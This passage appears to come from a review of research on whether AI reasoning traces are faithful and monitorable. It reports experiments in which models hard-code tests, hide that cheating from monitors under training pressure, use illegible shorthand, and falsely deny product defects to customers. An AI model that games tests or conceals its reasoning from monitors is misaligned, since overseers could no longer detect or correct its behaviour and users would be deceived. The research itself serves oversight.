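To check the scores, the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and had Nemotron3-Super-120B answer from the rest. The model kept most of its accuracy, whereas its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps. This is good evidence that low scores identify text a model doesn't need when it reads a trace. But later steps tend to score higher, so the remaining half may often have included a stated answer, the same confound Garcia found.

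A low score for one step does not show that the model didn't need it when writing the trace. The score depends on an answer forced right after the step, so a step that prepares for later work scores low. Writing "let x be the number of red pens" doesn't help a model that has to answer at once, even if every later equation uses x. Repetition also lowers scores. If a trace states a result twice, changing either statement may have no effect because the model can use the other, even though changing both would affect the answer. A check that finds no mistake can also score low because it leaves the answer unchanged, though it might have changed the answer if there had been a mistake.

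Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models, most of them large commercial or open-weight systems, with a method that doesn't require access to the models' output probabilities. They asked each model to reason step by step in its reply, removed one sentence, and gave it the question and the remaining sentences in a new prompt. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. On GSM8K, necessity was 8.8% for GPT-5.4, 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.4% for Kimi-K2.5, but 87.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 91.3% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They conclude that most frontier models write decorative reasoning, and they attribute the difference between models to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

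The low figures are believable, but they support a weaker conclusion. The new prompt contains the question, so a strong model can answer it without using the sentences. The sentences also come from the model's visible reply, and a commercial model may have done its actual reasoning in a hidden trace that outsiders can't edit.

Basu and Chakraborty consider the objection that the reasoning may be redundant. They argue that removing a step can disrupt at most one in k independent routes to an answer, so GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on classifying film reviews would imply a thousand routes. But if each route is enough by itself, two routes would bring necessity to zero, because removing a step from one leaves the other intact and the answer never changes.

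The high figures are harder to believe. When Basu and Chakraborty showed o4-mini a film review and one sentence of its own explanation, it repeated its original verdict only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between the two possible verdicts would match about half the time. Most likely, many replies contained no answer the scoring program could read, perhaps because the model ran out of tokens. The program would then count these replies as changed answers, which would raise the necessity score.

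The same problem may affect Kimi-K2.5, which scored 0% on the film reviews when asked for a direct answer. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompt formats and concluded that formatting was not the cause, but a model that couldn't judge the reviews at all should still have been right about half the time. They had already found one error of this kind in their scoring program, and correcting it reduced Claude Opus's necessity on classifying news articles from 73% to 3.5%. Until someone counts the unreadable replies, the contrast between o4-mini and the other models is weak evidence about how they were trained.

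### Resampling from successive prefixes

Editing a trace can add words that the model might never have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (*Thought Branches*, 2025) found that such edits had smaller and less stable effects on models' decisions than resampling did. They recommend generating many continuations and choosing one with the desired property, so that the altered trace is still text the model wrote.

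Deleting a step has a related problem, because the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the content no longer appears in the rest of the trace. They define a step's resilience as the number of attempts this takes, and they measure the effect on the output only once the content is gone.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use resampling to define which steps count. For each prefix of a trace, they estimate the probability that a continuation ends in the same final answer as the original trace. A step's advantage, A, is the change in that probability when the step is added:

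A = P(same answer | prefix and step) − P(same answer | prefix)

A step is consequential if, given the continuations the researchers sampled, there is at least a 95% posterior probability that its advantage is above a threshold δ or below −δ. Du and colleagues set δ at 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", which did not change the probability of its final answer. Later it wrote a similar sentence, "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", which led it to a wrong sign and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

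Meeting the 95% requirement takes many samples. Suppose 30 of 50 continuations sampled before a step reach the answer, and 40 of 50 sampled after it do. The estimated change is 20 points, but the posterior probability that the true change exceeds 10 points is only about 85%, so the step doesn't count. With 300 of 500 before and 400 of 500 after, the probability is above 99.9%, so the step counts.

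Du and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from each prefix. In the worst case, comparing two neighboring prefixes with 50 continuations each can reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or more, and detecting a 10-point change would take about 392 continuations per prefix. Testing every step separately also produces false positives. If a trace has 300 steps and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, about 15 steps will look important even if none is.

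They avoid both problems by assuming that the probability stays level for a while and then jumps. An algorithm divides the trace into level stretches and pools the samples within each one, so a stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 continuations. In simulations, this method found about three quarters of 20-point jumps and 96% of 30-point jumps, and it hardly ever marked a step in a trace where nothing changed. Its main weakness is gradual change. When the probability rose steadily over five steps, the method attributed the rise to just one of them 81% of the time.

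Consequential steps were rare. With thinking mode off, about 2% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps on math problems were consequential. Traces for AIME problems almost always had at least one, while traces for easier problems had fewer. A hint in the prompt can also make the reasoning irrelevant. The researchers gave the model 100 stories about everyday moral disputes and asked who was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its traces contained a consequential step, compared with 15% when the prompt suggested an answer.

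A step can be necessary and still have an advantage of zero, just as a necessary trace can carry no information about an answer that never varies. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model that evaluates a logical expression piece by piece and always gets it right. If the researcher cuts the trace before one of the pieces, the model writes that piece again, so having the step already in the trace doesn't make the answer any more probable. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model could have done without the step.

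Readers are bad at spotting the consequential steps in a trace. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out these steps from the text. On problems like those in the main dataset, the best model scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Fine-tuned models did better on traces that ended in a wrong answer but still did poorly on those that ended in a right one. This fits the earlier finding that people could hardly identify which sentence a later one depended on.

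In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues use the same definition and threshold, and call these pieces of text consequential spans. They report trace coverage, the share of traces with at least one such span, and span density, how often spans occur within traces. Both figures are necessary because a longer trace has more chances to contain a span. After their training, coverage rose, but the traces grew longer and the spans became less dense.

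Resampling also works when the output is a decision instead of an answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied how four open models decide whether to refuse a request. They cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and sampled eight final responses from each cut. They scored disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals, so an even split scores 1 and a seven-to-one split scores 0.44. Average disagreement was below 0.2 even at the 20% cut.

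Even if the responses sampled at one cut agree, later reasoning could still reverse the decision. They might all refuse when the trace is cut at 20% and all comply when it is cut at 60%. Ri and colleagues tested this more directly by finding passages where a trace switches from favoring refusal to favoring compliance, or the other way round. They sampled 100 responses from just before each switch and 100 from just after. About 74% of the switches came when at least 95% of the responses already agreed, so most of the apparent weighing happened after the decision was largely settled.

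### Choices that can change the result

| Choice | Error it can cause | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the change | A change near the end may only alter the stated answer. An early error has more steps to spread through, but the model also has more room to recover | Test the beginning, middle and end, with and without the stated answer |
| Type of change | The model may ignore an edit because it looks odd, or the replacement text may cause errors of its own. Changing numbers doesn't test the choice of method | Use more than one kind of edit, include a harmless one as a control, and compare with resampling |
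| Forced answer | A step that prepares for later work looks useless, and the model may copy an answer stated in the trace | Cut the trace before it states the answer, and compare with free continuation |
| Free continuation | The model may rewrite the missing step, so a trace it needs looks unnecessary | Also measure accuracy with no trace, and check whether the content reappears |
| Number of resamples | Too few samples miss real effects, and testing hundreds of steps separately produces false alarms | Work out the smallest detectable change in advance, and correct for the number of tests or pool neighboring prefixes |
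| Same context or a new prompt | In a new prompt, the model may answer from the question or reason again out of sight | Run the new prompt with the question alone |
| How to score the output | Unreadable replies may count as changed answers | Report unreadable replies separately and have people check a sample |

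## Where information scores and interventions agree and conflict

Suppose a model gives its own output a probability of 90% after its trace and 25% after an empty one. With the model as the decoder and the empty trace as the baseline, the information score is 1.85 bits. Removing the trace is also an intervention, so in this case the information score and the intervention's effect on the output's probability are the same measurement in different units.

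In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) score single steps this way too. They replace a step with an irrelevant fact and record how far the log probability of the original answer falls. This is a pointwise score with the altered trace as the baseline, so it depends on what happens to the rest of the trace. For Mistral-7B on arithmetic word problems, the average fall was 2.05 nats when the researchers kept the later steps unchanged, 1.04 when the model rewrote them, and 2.91 when the researchers deleted the step and everything after it.

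Many intervention tests record only whether the answer changes, so, like accuracy, they miss changes in confidence. For example, they can miss a fall from 95% to 60%, which the information score counts as 0.66 bits.

Information scores and interventions measure different things when the decoder is a second model, such as a monitor, rather than the model that wrote the trace. Removing the trace from the monitor's input shows how much the monitor's forecast depends on it, not how much the first model's output does. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe two errors that can follow. The trace may score low because the second model can solve the task unaided, even though the first model needed the trace. A trace that is a rationalization may also score high if the second model relies heavily on it.

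Information scores and interventions also conflict when the baseline is another trace. Swapping one of the model's traces for another tests whether the output depends on which trace the model wrote. The score can be zero even when the model couldn't answer without a trace, as in the multiplication example.

### How the results can conflict

A trace can predict the output while having little effect on it. Suppose a model hard-codes the tests on a task 97% of the time when it must answer immediately, and 98% of the time when it writes a trace first. A monitor with no information about this habit assigns hard-coding a probability of 50% before reading the trace, and 95% after reading "I'll just return the expected values" in it. The trace therefore raises the log-probability of hard-coding by 0.93 bits for the monitor and about 0.01 bits for the model.

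In the opposite case, the trace drives the output but the monitor can't read it. A private shorthand might raise the model's probability of its output from 25% to 95% and leave the monitor's at 25%. The steganographic gap is then 1.93 bits, and an intervention on the model alone would not reveal that the monitor can't read the trace.

Deleting one part of a trace at a time can miss the effect of repeated information. Suppose a trace states a key result twice and the model gives its answer a probability of 95%. Deleting either copy leaves the probability at 95%, so each copy scores zero. Deleting both lowers it to 30%, a loss of 1.66 bits.

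Real traces contain a lot of repetition. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes an 86-step trace from DeepSeek-R1 in which a judge could recover the answer from the first step alone. The other 85 steps were repeat derivations of the answer or doubts about the problem's wording. But in a 45-step trace on converting between number bases, the judge could not recover the answer from any shorter version.

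Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, account for repetition by deleting steps cumulatively, so that once one copy of a result is gone, deleting the other changes the answer. They used only math problems that the model got wrong in at least four of five tries when it had no trace, and they discarded steps that gave away the answer on their own. The steps they had to keep made up 18% to 31% of the part of the trace needed to reach the answer, so most steps could be removed even though the model needed the trace as a whole.

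An artificial error causes a different conflict. A model might write "3 × 12 = 36" in every one of its traces, but give a wrong answer half the time if a researcher changes 36 to 38. This shows that the model can follow a false product, but it doesn't show that the model's own traces ever cause wrong answers. Edits can also understate an effect. When Macar and colleagues studied models deciding whether to blackmail someone, handwritten changes to the trace had little effect, but replacement sentences generated by the model itself reduced blackmail by up to 100% for some targets.

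Even two interventions on the same items can disagree. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared text edits with activation patches, the edit alone produced the predicted answer in 111 cases and the patch alone in 14. An intervention's result therefore can't automatically be treated as ground truth for an information score.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues consider a trace faithful if the prompt affects the output only through the trace. They divide faithfulness into three properties. A trace is sufficient if reading it alone leaves little uncertainty about the output (H(O|Z) is low). It is complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the output beyond what the trace provides (I(X;O|Z) is close to zero). It is necessary if altering it changes the output.

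Sufficiency and completeness describe how prompts, traces and outputs occur together, so a large enough set of transcripts could in principle reveal them. Transcripts alone can't establish necessity, which depends on what the model would have done with a different trace.

The three properties are not quite logically independent, although Jia and colleagues say they are. I(X;O|Z) can never exceed H(O|Z), so a trace that fully determines the output is automatically complete. A trace that ends with "the answer is C" therefore passes both tests, even if the model chose C because of a hint that never appears in the trace.

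The estimates rely on two techniques. One blocks attention, the mechanism that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the answer can't draw directly on the prompt or on the trace. The other calculates gradients, which measure how much a small change in each earlier token would affect the answer's loss.

| Property | How Jia and colleagues estimate it | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
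| Sufficiency | The entropy of a separate reference model's forecast from the trace alone | A confident but wrong forecast also has low entropy |
| Completeness | The change in the answer's probabilities when the answer can't attend to the prompt, or the prompt's share of the gradient | The model read the prompt while writing the trace, so the trace's activations may carry facts that its text omits |
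| Necessity | The change in the answer's probabilities when the answer can't attend to the trace, or the trace's share of the gradient | A longer trace has more tokens over which to add up the gradient |

KL-Nec, the attention-based estimate of necessity, is the KL divergence between the model's answer probabilities with and without access to the trace. It is the same as the model's own information score averaged over its possible outputs, except that the researchers hide the trace instead of deleting it.

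To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model science questions with hints, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four frontier models judged that 89.4% of Qwen's traces and 54.3% of DeepSeek's acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures, but DeepSeek scored higher on KL-Nec, so Jia and colleagues consider KL-Nec unreliable.

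This is a weak reason to reject KL-Nec. With only two models, a measure that ranked them at random would be right half the time. The judges also assessed whether the trace disclosed the hint rather than whether the model depended on the trace. A model can take a hinted answer straight from the prompt and still mention the hint in its trace, and KL-Nec should be low for such a model. KL-Nec may therefore have correctly ranked the models by how much they needed their traces. Separately, the attention-based estimate of completeness became unstable when the model was almost certain of its answer.

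Jia and colleagues have better evidence from a direct intervention. They trained a small model on arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, which was right three times in four. They then changed the guess either in the prompt or in the trace and compared how far each change moved the answer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the copy in the prompt increasingly had more influence than the copy in the trace. With three of their four alternative training methods, the copy in the trace had roughly as much influence as the one in the prompt, or more.

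They also trained models to repair code, rewarding them for passing visible tests. Under every training method, the models learned to hard-code those tests in lookup tables. After ordinary training, the traces almost never revealed this. One alternative method let only the trace's tokens contribute directly to weight updates. After that training, a language-model judge found that nearly all of the traces behind hard-coded programs revealed the cheating. The sufficiency and completeness estimates also improved, though copying the lookup table into the trace might be enough to improve them. Such a copy would still help a monitor.

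### Comparing the stated logic with the model's dependence

A trace can depend on its own earlier steps in ways that its argument doesn't show. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure this by first having a language model pick out, for each step, the smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. They call this set the step's semantic support. For each token of the step, they then calculate

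D₁ = KL(p(token | prompt, all earlier steps) ‖ p(token | prompt, support))

D₂ = KL(p(token | prompt, support) ‖ p(token | prompt))

Every context also includes the part of the step the model has already written. D₁ is the dependence on text outside the support, and D₂ is the dependence on the support. Unfaithfulness is D₁/(D₁ + D₂), with both terms summed over the whole trace and the answer. Inefficiency is the share of the total that comes from steps that don't lead to the answer.

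Suppose a trace for the problem about boxes of pens includes a digression about prices, and the total dependence is 2 bits. Text outside the support contributes 0.3 bits, so unfaithfulness is 15%. The digression accounts for 0.4 bits, so inefficiency is 20%.

Liu and colleagues present these quantities as mutual information, which is correct only if the model's predictions from a shortened trace match the true frequencies across all the traces it might have written. This condition fails in the multiplication example, where the mutual information is zero but deleting the working changes the model's predictions a lot. In practice, the method is an intervention that deletes steps and measures the effect in units of information.

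It handles repetition well. If a trace states a result twice, the support needs only one copy. Deleting the other copy changes nothing, so D₁ is close to zero, but deleting both makes D₂ large.

To test the unfaithfulness score, Liu and colleagues told Qwen3-30B that an expert endorsed its original answer and instructed it not to mention the endorsement. On competition mathematics, the score for the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0%, while the score for the whole response hardly changed. When they instead supplied an outline of intermediate goals, the whole-response score rose from 17.7% to 18.9% in mathematics and from 26.0% to 32.8% on questions that require combining several facts. The scores rose where they expected, though only slightly in mathematics. A hidden hint can affect the score only indirectly, because the contexts being compared differ only in their earlier steps.

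An instruction to avoid redundant reasoning cut inefficiency on the same mathematics benchmark from 35.6% to 17.7%. Inefficiency averaged only about 8% on a broader set of responses, so those questions had unusually many digressions. Removing every step that didn't lead to the answer and then regenerating the answer changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten model-dataset combinations.

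The model tended to be less certain of answers with higher unfaithfulness, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. Neither unfaithfulness nor inefficiency was consistently related to correctness, so an auditor can't use them to find wrong answers. The scores depend on the model that identifies the supporting steps, but replacing it with either of two others changed the results only slightly.

### Answers the model had before its trace

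A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. If it can predict the model's answer before the model starts its trace, that answer may already be determined. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this with five instruction-tuned models of up to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They also replaced the trace in 50 correct responses per model and task with either an ellipsis or a similar trace that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

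| Task | AUROC of the probe before the trace | Answers changed by removing the trace | Answers changed by a misleading trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behavior | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging sentences about sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms, the models rarely needed a trace but often followed a misleading one. Cox and colleagues conclude that a model can form an answer early and that later text can still override it. A researcher who tested only misleading traces would have concluded that the models depended on their reasoning.

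Probes and interventions can also disagree. On logical deduction, the probe for Qwen 2.5-3B had an AUROC of only 0.69, yet removing the trace changed none of the 50 answers. The model may have worked out the answer only as it gave it, or the probe may have been too simple to detect the answer. A low probe score therefore isn't evidence that the model needed its trace.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model used the information. Cox and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found, which changed answers much more often than pushing them in random directions. But they did this at every token, including the answer tokens, so they may have altered the answer directly. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, the same push hardly changed any answers, and the probes were much weaker on every task except anachronisms.

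Other evidence suggests that reasoning models can make decisions early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before it wrote any reasoning. Steering the model's activations changed its behavior in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often rationalized the changed decision in its new trace.

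How early a model settles on an answer depends on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, probes and forced answers revealed the final answer well before a monitor could find it in the text. On harder science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, though their accuracies matched more closely for DeepSeek-R1. Part of the gap on MMLU arises because the monitor could decline to answer when the text didn't yet indicate an answer, so its score reflects what the trace disclosed rather than the best prediction the monitor could have made.

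*Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that can choose not to act. Their decision about whether to act seemed to form late in the trace. Three quarters of the way through, probes did no better than a text-only baseline, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.68, but they reached 0.976 at the end. The paper warns that a probe at that point may simply be detecting what the model has just written.

### Whether prediction is enough for monitoring

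A monitor that only reads traces may need them only to predict the model's behavior, not to cause it. For example, an operator who wants to block hard-coded programs can use any sentence that reliably precedes them, whether or not the model needed to write it. A model can also depend on its trace without disclosing what influenced its answer. In the medical-diagnosis experiment, models needed their traces but almost never mentioned the influence of the patient's sex.

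Jia and colleagues take the opposite view, that a trace is useful for monitoring only when it faithfully reflects how the model produced its answer. This view deserves serious consideration because further training can change what a model writes. If a model doesn't need to write "I'll just return the expected values", training could remove the sentence without lowering the model's reward, whereas removing a plan that the model has to write out to carry it out would lower its reward.

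*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) shows that a text can predict a model's decision but stop predicting it once the text is edited. The researchers had 12 models fill in a structure, such as a checklist, and then make a decision that should follow from it by a fixed rule. On a fact-checking task, the decision matched the model's own checklist in 72% of cases on average, but it matched both the original and a version the researchers had edited in only 49%. The largest Qwen3 model's decision matched its own record of a program's execution 74% of the time, but matched an edited record only 17% of the time.

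This matters more to someone who wants to steer a model by correcting its plan, as a doctor might correct a diagnostic checklist, than to a monitor that only reads the text. Ignoring an edit can be sensible when the edit puts a false value in the record and the model can still see the program. Most of the problem disappeared when an external tool applied the rule, so some failures also came from difficulty in applying it.

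Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, found a similar separation inside models. They identified internal features active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after a trace, then removed these shared features. Cases with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than average to show an above-median effect on the answer. High overlap is therefore weak evidence that the shared features drive the answer.

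A monitor that predicts well on held-out cases is useful for that model under similar conditions, even if the trace isn't causally faithful. Whether the model needs the trace affects how long the monitor will stay useful, so an operator whose monitor relies on a trace the model doesn't need should retest the monitor after every round of training.

### What each combination of results supports

| Result of altering the trace | Information score | Conclusion |
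|---|---|---|
| Removing the trace changes the output | The monitor gains about as much as the model from similar starting points | The trace is load-bearing and the monitor can use it for this target. The trace may still omit other influences |
| Removing the trace changes the output | The model gains but the monitor doesn't | The monitor can't use the information, unless it already predicts well from the prompt. Check its loss without the trace, then try other decoders |
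| Removing the trace changes nothing | The monitor gains | The trace discloses something that the model didn't need to write. Monitoring works for now but may not survive further training |
| Removing the trace changes nothing | The monitor gains nothing | The trace adds nothing for this monitor and target. The operator has to rely on the prompt, the output or the model's activations |
| Removing the trace changes the output | The score against the model's other traces is zero | The model needs a trace, but all its traces lead to the same output |
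| Deleting any one step changes nothing, but removing the whole trace changes the output | Single steps score near zero and the whole trace scores high | The trace is load-bearing, but its steps repeat each other or the model can replace them |
| A misleading trace changes the output, but removing the trace doesn't | The model gains little from its own trace | The model can answer without a trace but follows text in its context. This doesn't show that it relied on its original reasoning |
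| Removing the trace changes the output | A probe predicts the output before the trace begins | The activations contain clues to the output, but the model still needs the trace to produce it |
| The output doesn't follow edits to the trace | The monitor predicts well from unedited traces | The operator can monitor by reading the trace but shouldn't expect to control the model by editing it |

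## Whether a higher score makes monitoring work better

An information score matters for oversight only if monitors catch more misbehavior when the score rises. Researchers need measures of monitoring that don't use the score to check this.

### Two outside yardsticks

Guan and colleagues built three kinds of evaluation, which differ in what the monitor must identify. In an outcome-property evaluation, the monitor predicts a fact about the output, such as whether the model tampered with the tests on an impossible coding task.

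In a process evaluation, the monitor has to find the method the model used. Experts list the known ways to solve a math or physics problem. Because the answer is hard to guess, a model that gets it right has almost certainly used one of them. One problem asks for the speed of a muon, given how far it travels before it decays. The trace counts as monitorable if the monitor finds any of three listed solutions in it, such as one that uses the Lorentz factor.

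In an intervention evaluation, the monitor has to work out why the model's behavior changed. Suppose a model picks option D 25% of the time without a hint, and 85% of the time when the prompt hints at D. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71% of the D answers, but nobody can tell which ones. Guan and colleagues therefore give the monitor a sensitivity of 1 if it attributes at least 71% of the D answers to the hint, and 0.5 if it attributes half that share.

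Their metric, g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. Unlike F1, the metric doesn't depend on how common the behavior is. If a monitor catches 99% of cheating programs and clears 99% of honest ones, its g-mean² is 0.98 whether cheating programs make up 50% of the total or 1%, but its F1 drops from 0.99 at 50% to 0.66 at 1%.

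An information score depends on how common the behavior is. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 90% of cheating programs and 90% of honest ones. Its verdicts carry 0.53 bits about cheating if half of the programs cheat, but only 0.025 bits if one in a hundred does, because there is little uncertainty to remove. Its g-mean² is 0.81 in both cases, so g-mean² is better for comparing models that cheat at different rates. But g-mean² has no baseline, so it includes anything the monitor could have predicted without the trace. Guan and colleagues address this by comparing monitors that read only the trace, only the actions and answer, or everything.

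By this metric, most of the reasoning models OpenAI tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI reports very low monitorability on one set of moral disputes, which tests whether a monitor can tell when the model is siding with the user. Monitorability held up over two large reinforcement learning runs, although OpenAI has since become less optimistic about later models. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it uses more compute. Asking the model a follow-up question about its behavior also improves monitorability, especially if the monitor can read the new reasoning as well as the new answer.

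Guan and colleagues tested whether their evaluations could detect a drop in monitorability. When they trained a model to obscure its reasoning in general, its g-mean² fell sharply. When they trained another to avoid three specific topics, monitorability fell on only one of the 13 evaluations, so a developer who tracked just a few of them could easily have missed the drop.

Scott Emmons and colleagues proposed a simpler measure in October 2025. A language model judge rates a trace's legibility and coverage from 0 to 4. Legibility is how easily an unaided person could follow the reasoning, and coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer appears in the trace. The ratings don't require labeled misbehavior or the model's probabilities. However, the judge doesn't have to predict anything from the trace, so a clear, detailed trace can score high even if it misleads a monitor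 about what the model will do.

### Three training environments

Anwar and colleagues tested whether the score and monitoring improve together by training models on three tasks where cheating is rewarded. The first was the coding task with two visible tests and a hidden one. The second used hard math problems with a faulty grader that accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In the third, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It was rewarded if the translation compiled, so it could cheat by writing something trivially true.

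The researchers compared a reward for the task alone with one that also applied "monitor pressure" by favoring traces the monitor judged genuine. In a third setup, they added the information score, using the model's other attempts as the baseline. The table shows averages over two or three runs at the end of training. The last column shows the accuracy of a monitor that calls every output genuine, calculated from the cheating rate.

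| Task | Reward | Score (nats per token) | Cheating | Monitor accuracy | Always "genuine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task | 0.002 | 95.7% | 92.5% | 4.3% |
| Coding | Task and monitor | 0.004 | 72.0% | 28.5% | 28.0% |
| Coding | Task, monitor and score | 0.030 | 11.9% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| Math | Task | −0.116 | 99.1% | 31.9% | 0.9% |
| Math | Task and monitor | −0.160 | 96.9% | 6.4% | 3.1% |
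| Math | Task, monitor and score | 0.069 | 1.3% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| Lean | Task | 0.019 | 85.1% | 16.0% | 14.9% |
| Lean | Task and monitor | 0.023 | 98.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Lean | Task, monitor and score | 0.059 | 25.8% | 51.2% | 74.2% |

Adding the score to the reward greatly reduced cheating on all three tasks. Monitor accuracy also rose, but mostly because the model cheated less, so the rise is weak evidence that the monitor got better at spotting cheats. On coding, the monitor was barely more accurate than one that never flags anything, and on math and Lean it was less accurate.

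That change is valuable in itself, but it came with lower accuracy. With the score in the reward, 71% of programs, 19% of math answers and 23% of Lean translations were fully correct, compared with 78%, 24% and 34% for models trained on the true objective with no loophole.

Some models had similar scores but very different monitor accuracy. On coding, the score was close to zero both after training on the task alone and under monitor pressure, but the monitor was right 92% and 28% of the time, respectively. On Lean, the model trained on the task alone and the one trained on the true objective both scored 0.019, but monitor accuracy was 16% and 79%, respectively. The score covers everything in the output, not just whether the model cheated.

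During training under monitor pressure, the score and monitor accuracy moved together on two of the tasks. Over windows of about 500 training steps, their correlation averaged 0.84 on coding and 0.48 on math, but only 0.08 on Lean. When the reward included the score, the correlations were 0.19 on coding, −0.12 on math and −0.04 on Lean.

The high correlations may not mean that a higher score makes monitoring work better. Anwar and colleagues smoothed both series and averaged them over the runs before correlating them, and two smooth curves that drift in the same direction correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. A monitor that rarely flags anything will also lose accuracy as cheating becomes more common, whatever happens to the traces. The low correlations on coding and math may be harmless, because accuracy stayed high there and varied little. A developer who trains on the score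 can't then rely on it to measure how well monitoring works.

Compared with training on the task alone, adding both the monitor and the score also raised coverage ratings, from 0.81 to 2.60 on coding and from 0.98 to 2.47 on Lean. Legibility was above 3.9 for every model, including those whose traces hid their cheating. On math, coverage was 3.27 under monitor pressure, where the monitor missed more than 90% of the cheating, and 3.33 with the score added. A monitor can therefore miss misbehavior even when coverage and legibility ratings are both high.

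### Telling the model how the score works

A model that understood the score might find ways to inflate it. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA questions with three prompts: a standard one, one stating that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, and one explaining the estimator and how to exploit it.

| Prompt | Score (nats per token) | Traces with at least two copies of the answer | Traces judged to be gaming the score | Coverage |
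|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.051 | 3.8% | 0.1% | 3.81 |
| Says that predictability earns reward | 0.064 | 55.1% | 0.9% | 3.52 |
| Explains the estimator | 0.058 | 26.0% | 1.1% | 3.81 |

Anwar and colleagues conclude that gaming was rare and made no meaningful difference to the score. Few traces discussed the grading openly, but the score was 26% higher with the first hint and 14% higher with the second. Repeated answers also became much more common. Accuracy rose too, from 82% to at least 90%, so copying may not explain the whole increase in the score.

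Copying answers has limited value because the model's other attempts, which serve as the baseline, often lead to the same answer. In the test, a fairly capable model didn't abandon its reasoning for copied answers within 500 training steps, even when given instructions for exploiting the score.

### Training a model to be more monitorable

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues use the score without any reward for the task, labels or monitor verdicts. They mostly start from models whose traces have become less useful to a monitor, and try to repair them. The objective is to

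maximize the score of the least informative traces, subject to D ≤ ε

Within each group of attempts at a prompt, they cap the scores at the 75th percentile, so the model gains nothing by improving a trace that is already informative. D, the χ² divergence, measures how far the model's outputs after a given trace have moved from the starting model's outputs after the same trace. It is the average of (new probability / old probability − 1)² over the starting model's outputs. For example, if a trace used to lead to two programs equally often and now leads to one 75% of the time and the other 25%, D is 0.25. The limit, ε, was between 0.2 and 1. The score changes only how the model writes its traces, and the limit applies to how it writes outputs.

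In one experiment, the researchers started from a version of GPT-OSS-120B that they had trained to write shorter traces. They rated monitorability as the geometric mean of coverage and legibility. Shortening the traces had reduced this rating from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA Diamond. Training on the score recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It also recovered 42% of the loss on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME, although the training used neither test. The gains were modest, since 56% of the loss on GPQA Diamond is less than 0.2 points on a four-point scale. Rewarding longer traces was competitive with training on the score in this experiment.

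Two other starting models concealed misbehavior. One hard-coded the tests in most of its programs. The other answered customers' questions about a company's products and often denied defects that the company's internal records confirmed. The table shows the results before and after training on the score.

| Measure | Coding | Customer support |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating programs, or false denials of a defect | 86.3% → 26.6% | 55.6% → 24.5% |
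| Share of these that the monitor caught | 1.4% → 37.4% | 39.5% → 93.1% |
| False alarms | 2.9% → 3.9% | 9.4% → 0.8% |
| Programs that passed every test, or defects disclosed | 11.2% → 48.6% | 17.3% → 74.6% |
| Average length of a trace (tokens) | 53 → 237 | 124 → 122 |

Applying OpenAI's metric to these figures gives an increase from 0.01 to 0.36 on coding and from 0.36 to 0.92 on customer support. The coding monitor improved greatly but still missed most of the remaining cheats.

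Longer traces don't explain the improvement on coding. The researchers trained another copy of the starting model with a reward for length alone until its traces averaged 233 tokens, and the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating. Among traces of 61 to 150 tokens, the monitor caught 2.1% of the cheating before training on the score and 32.0% after. In customer support, the traces didn't get longer.

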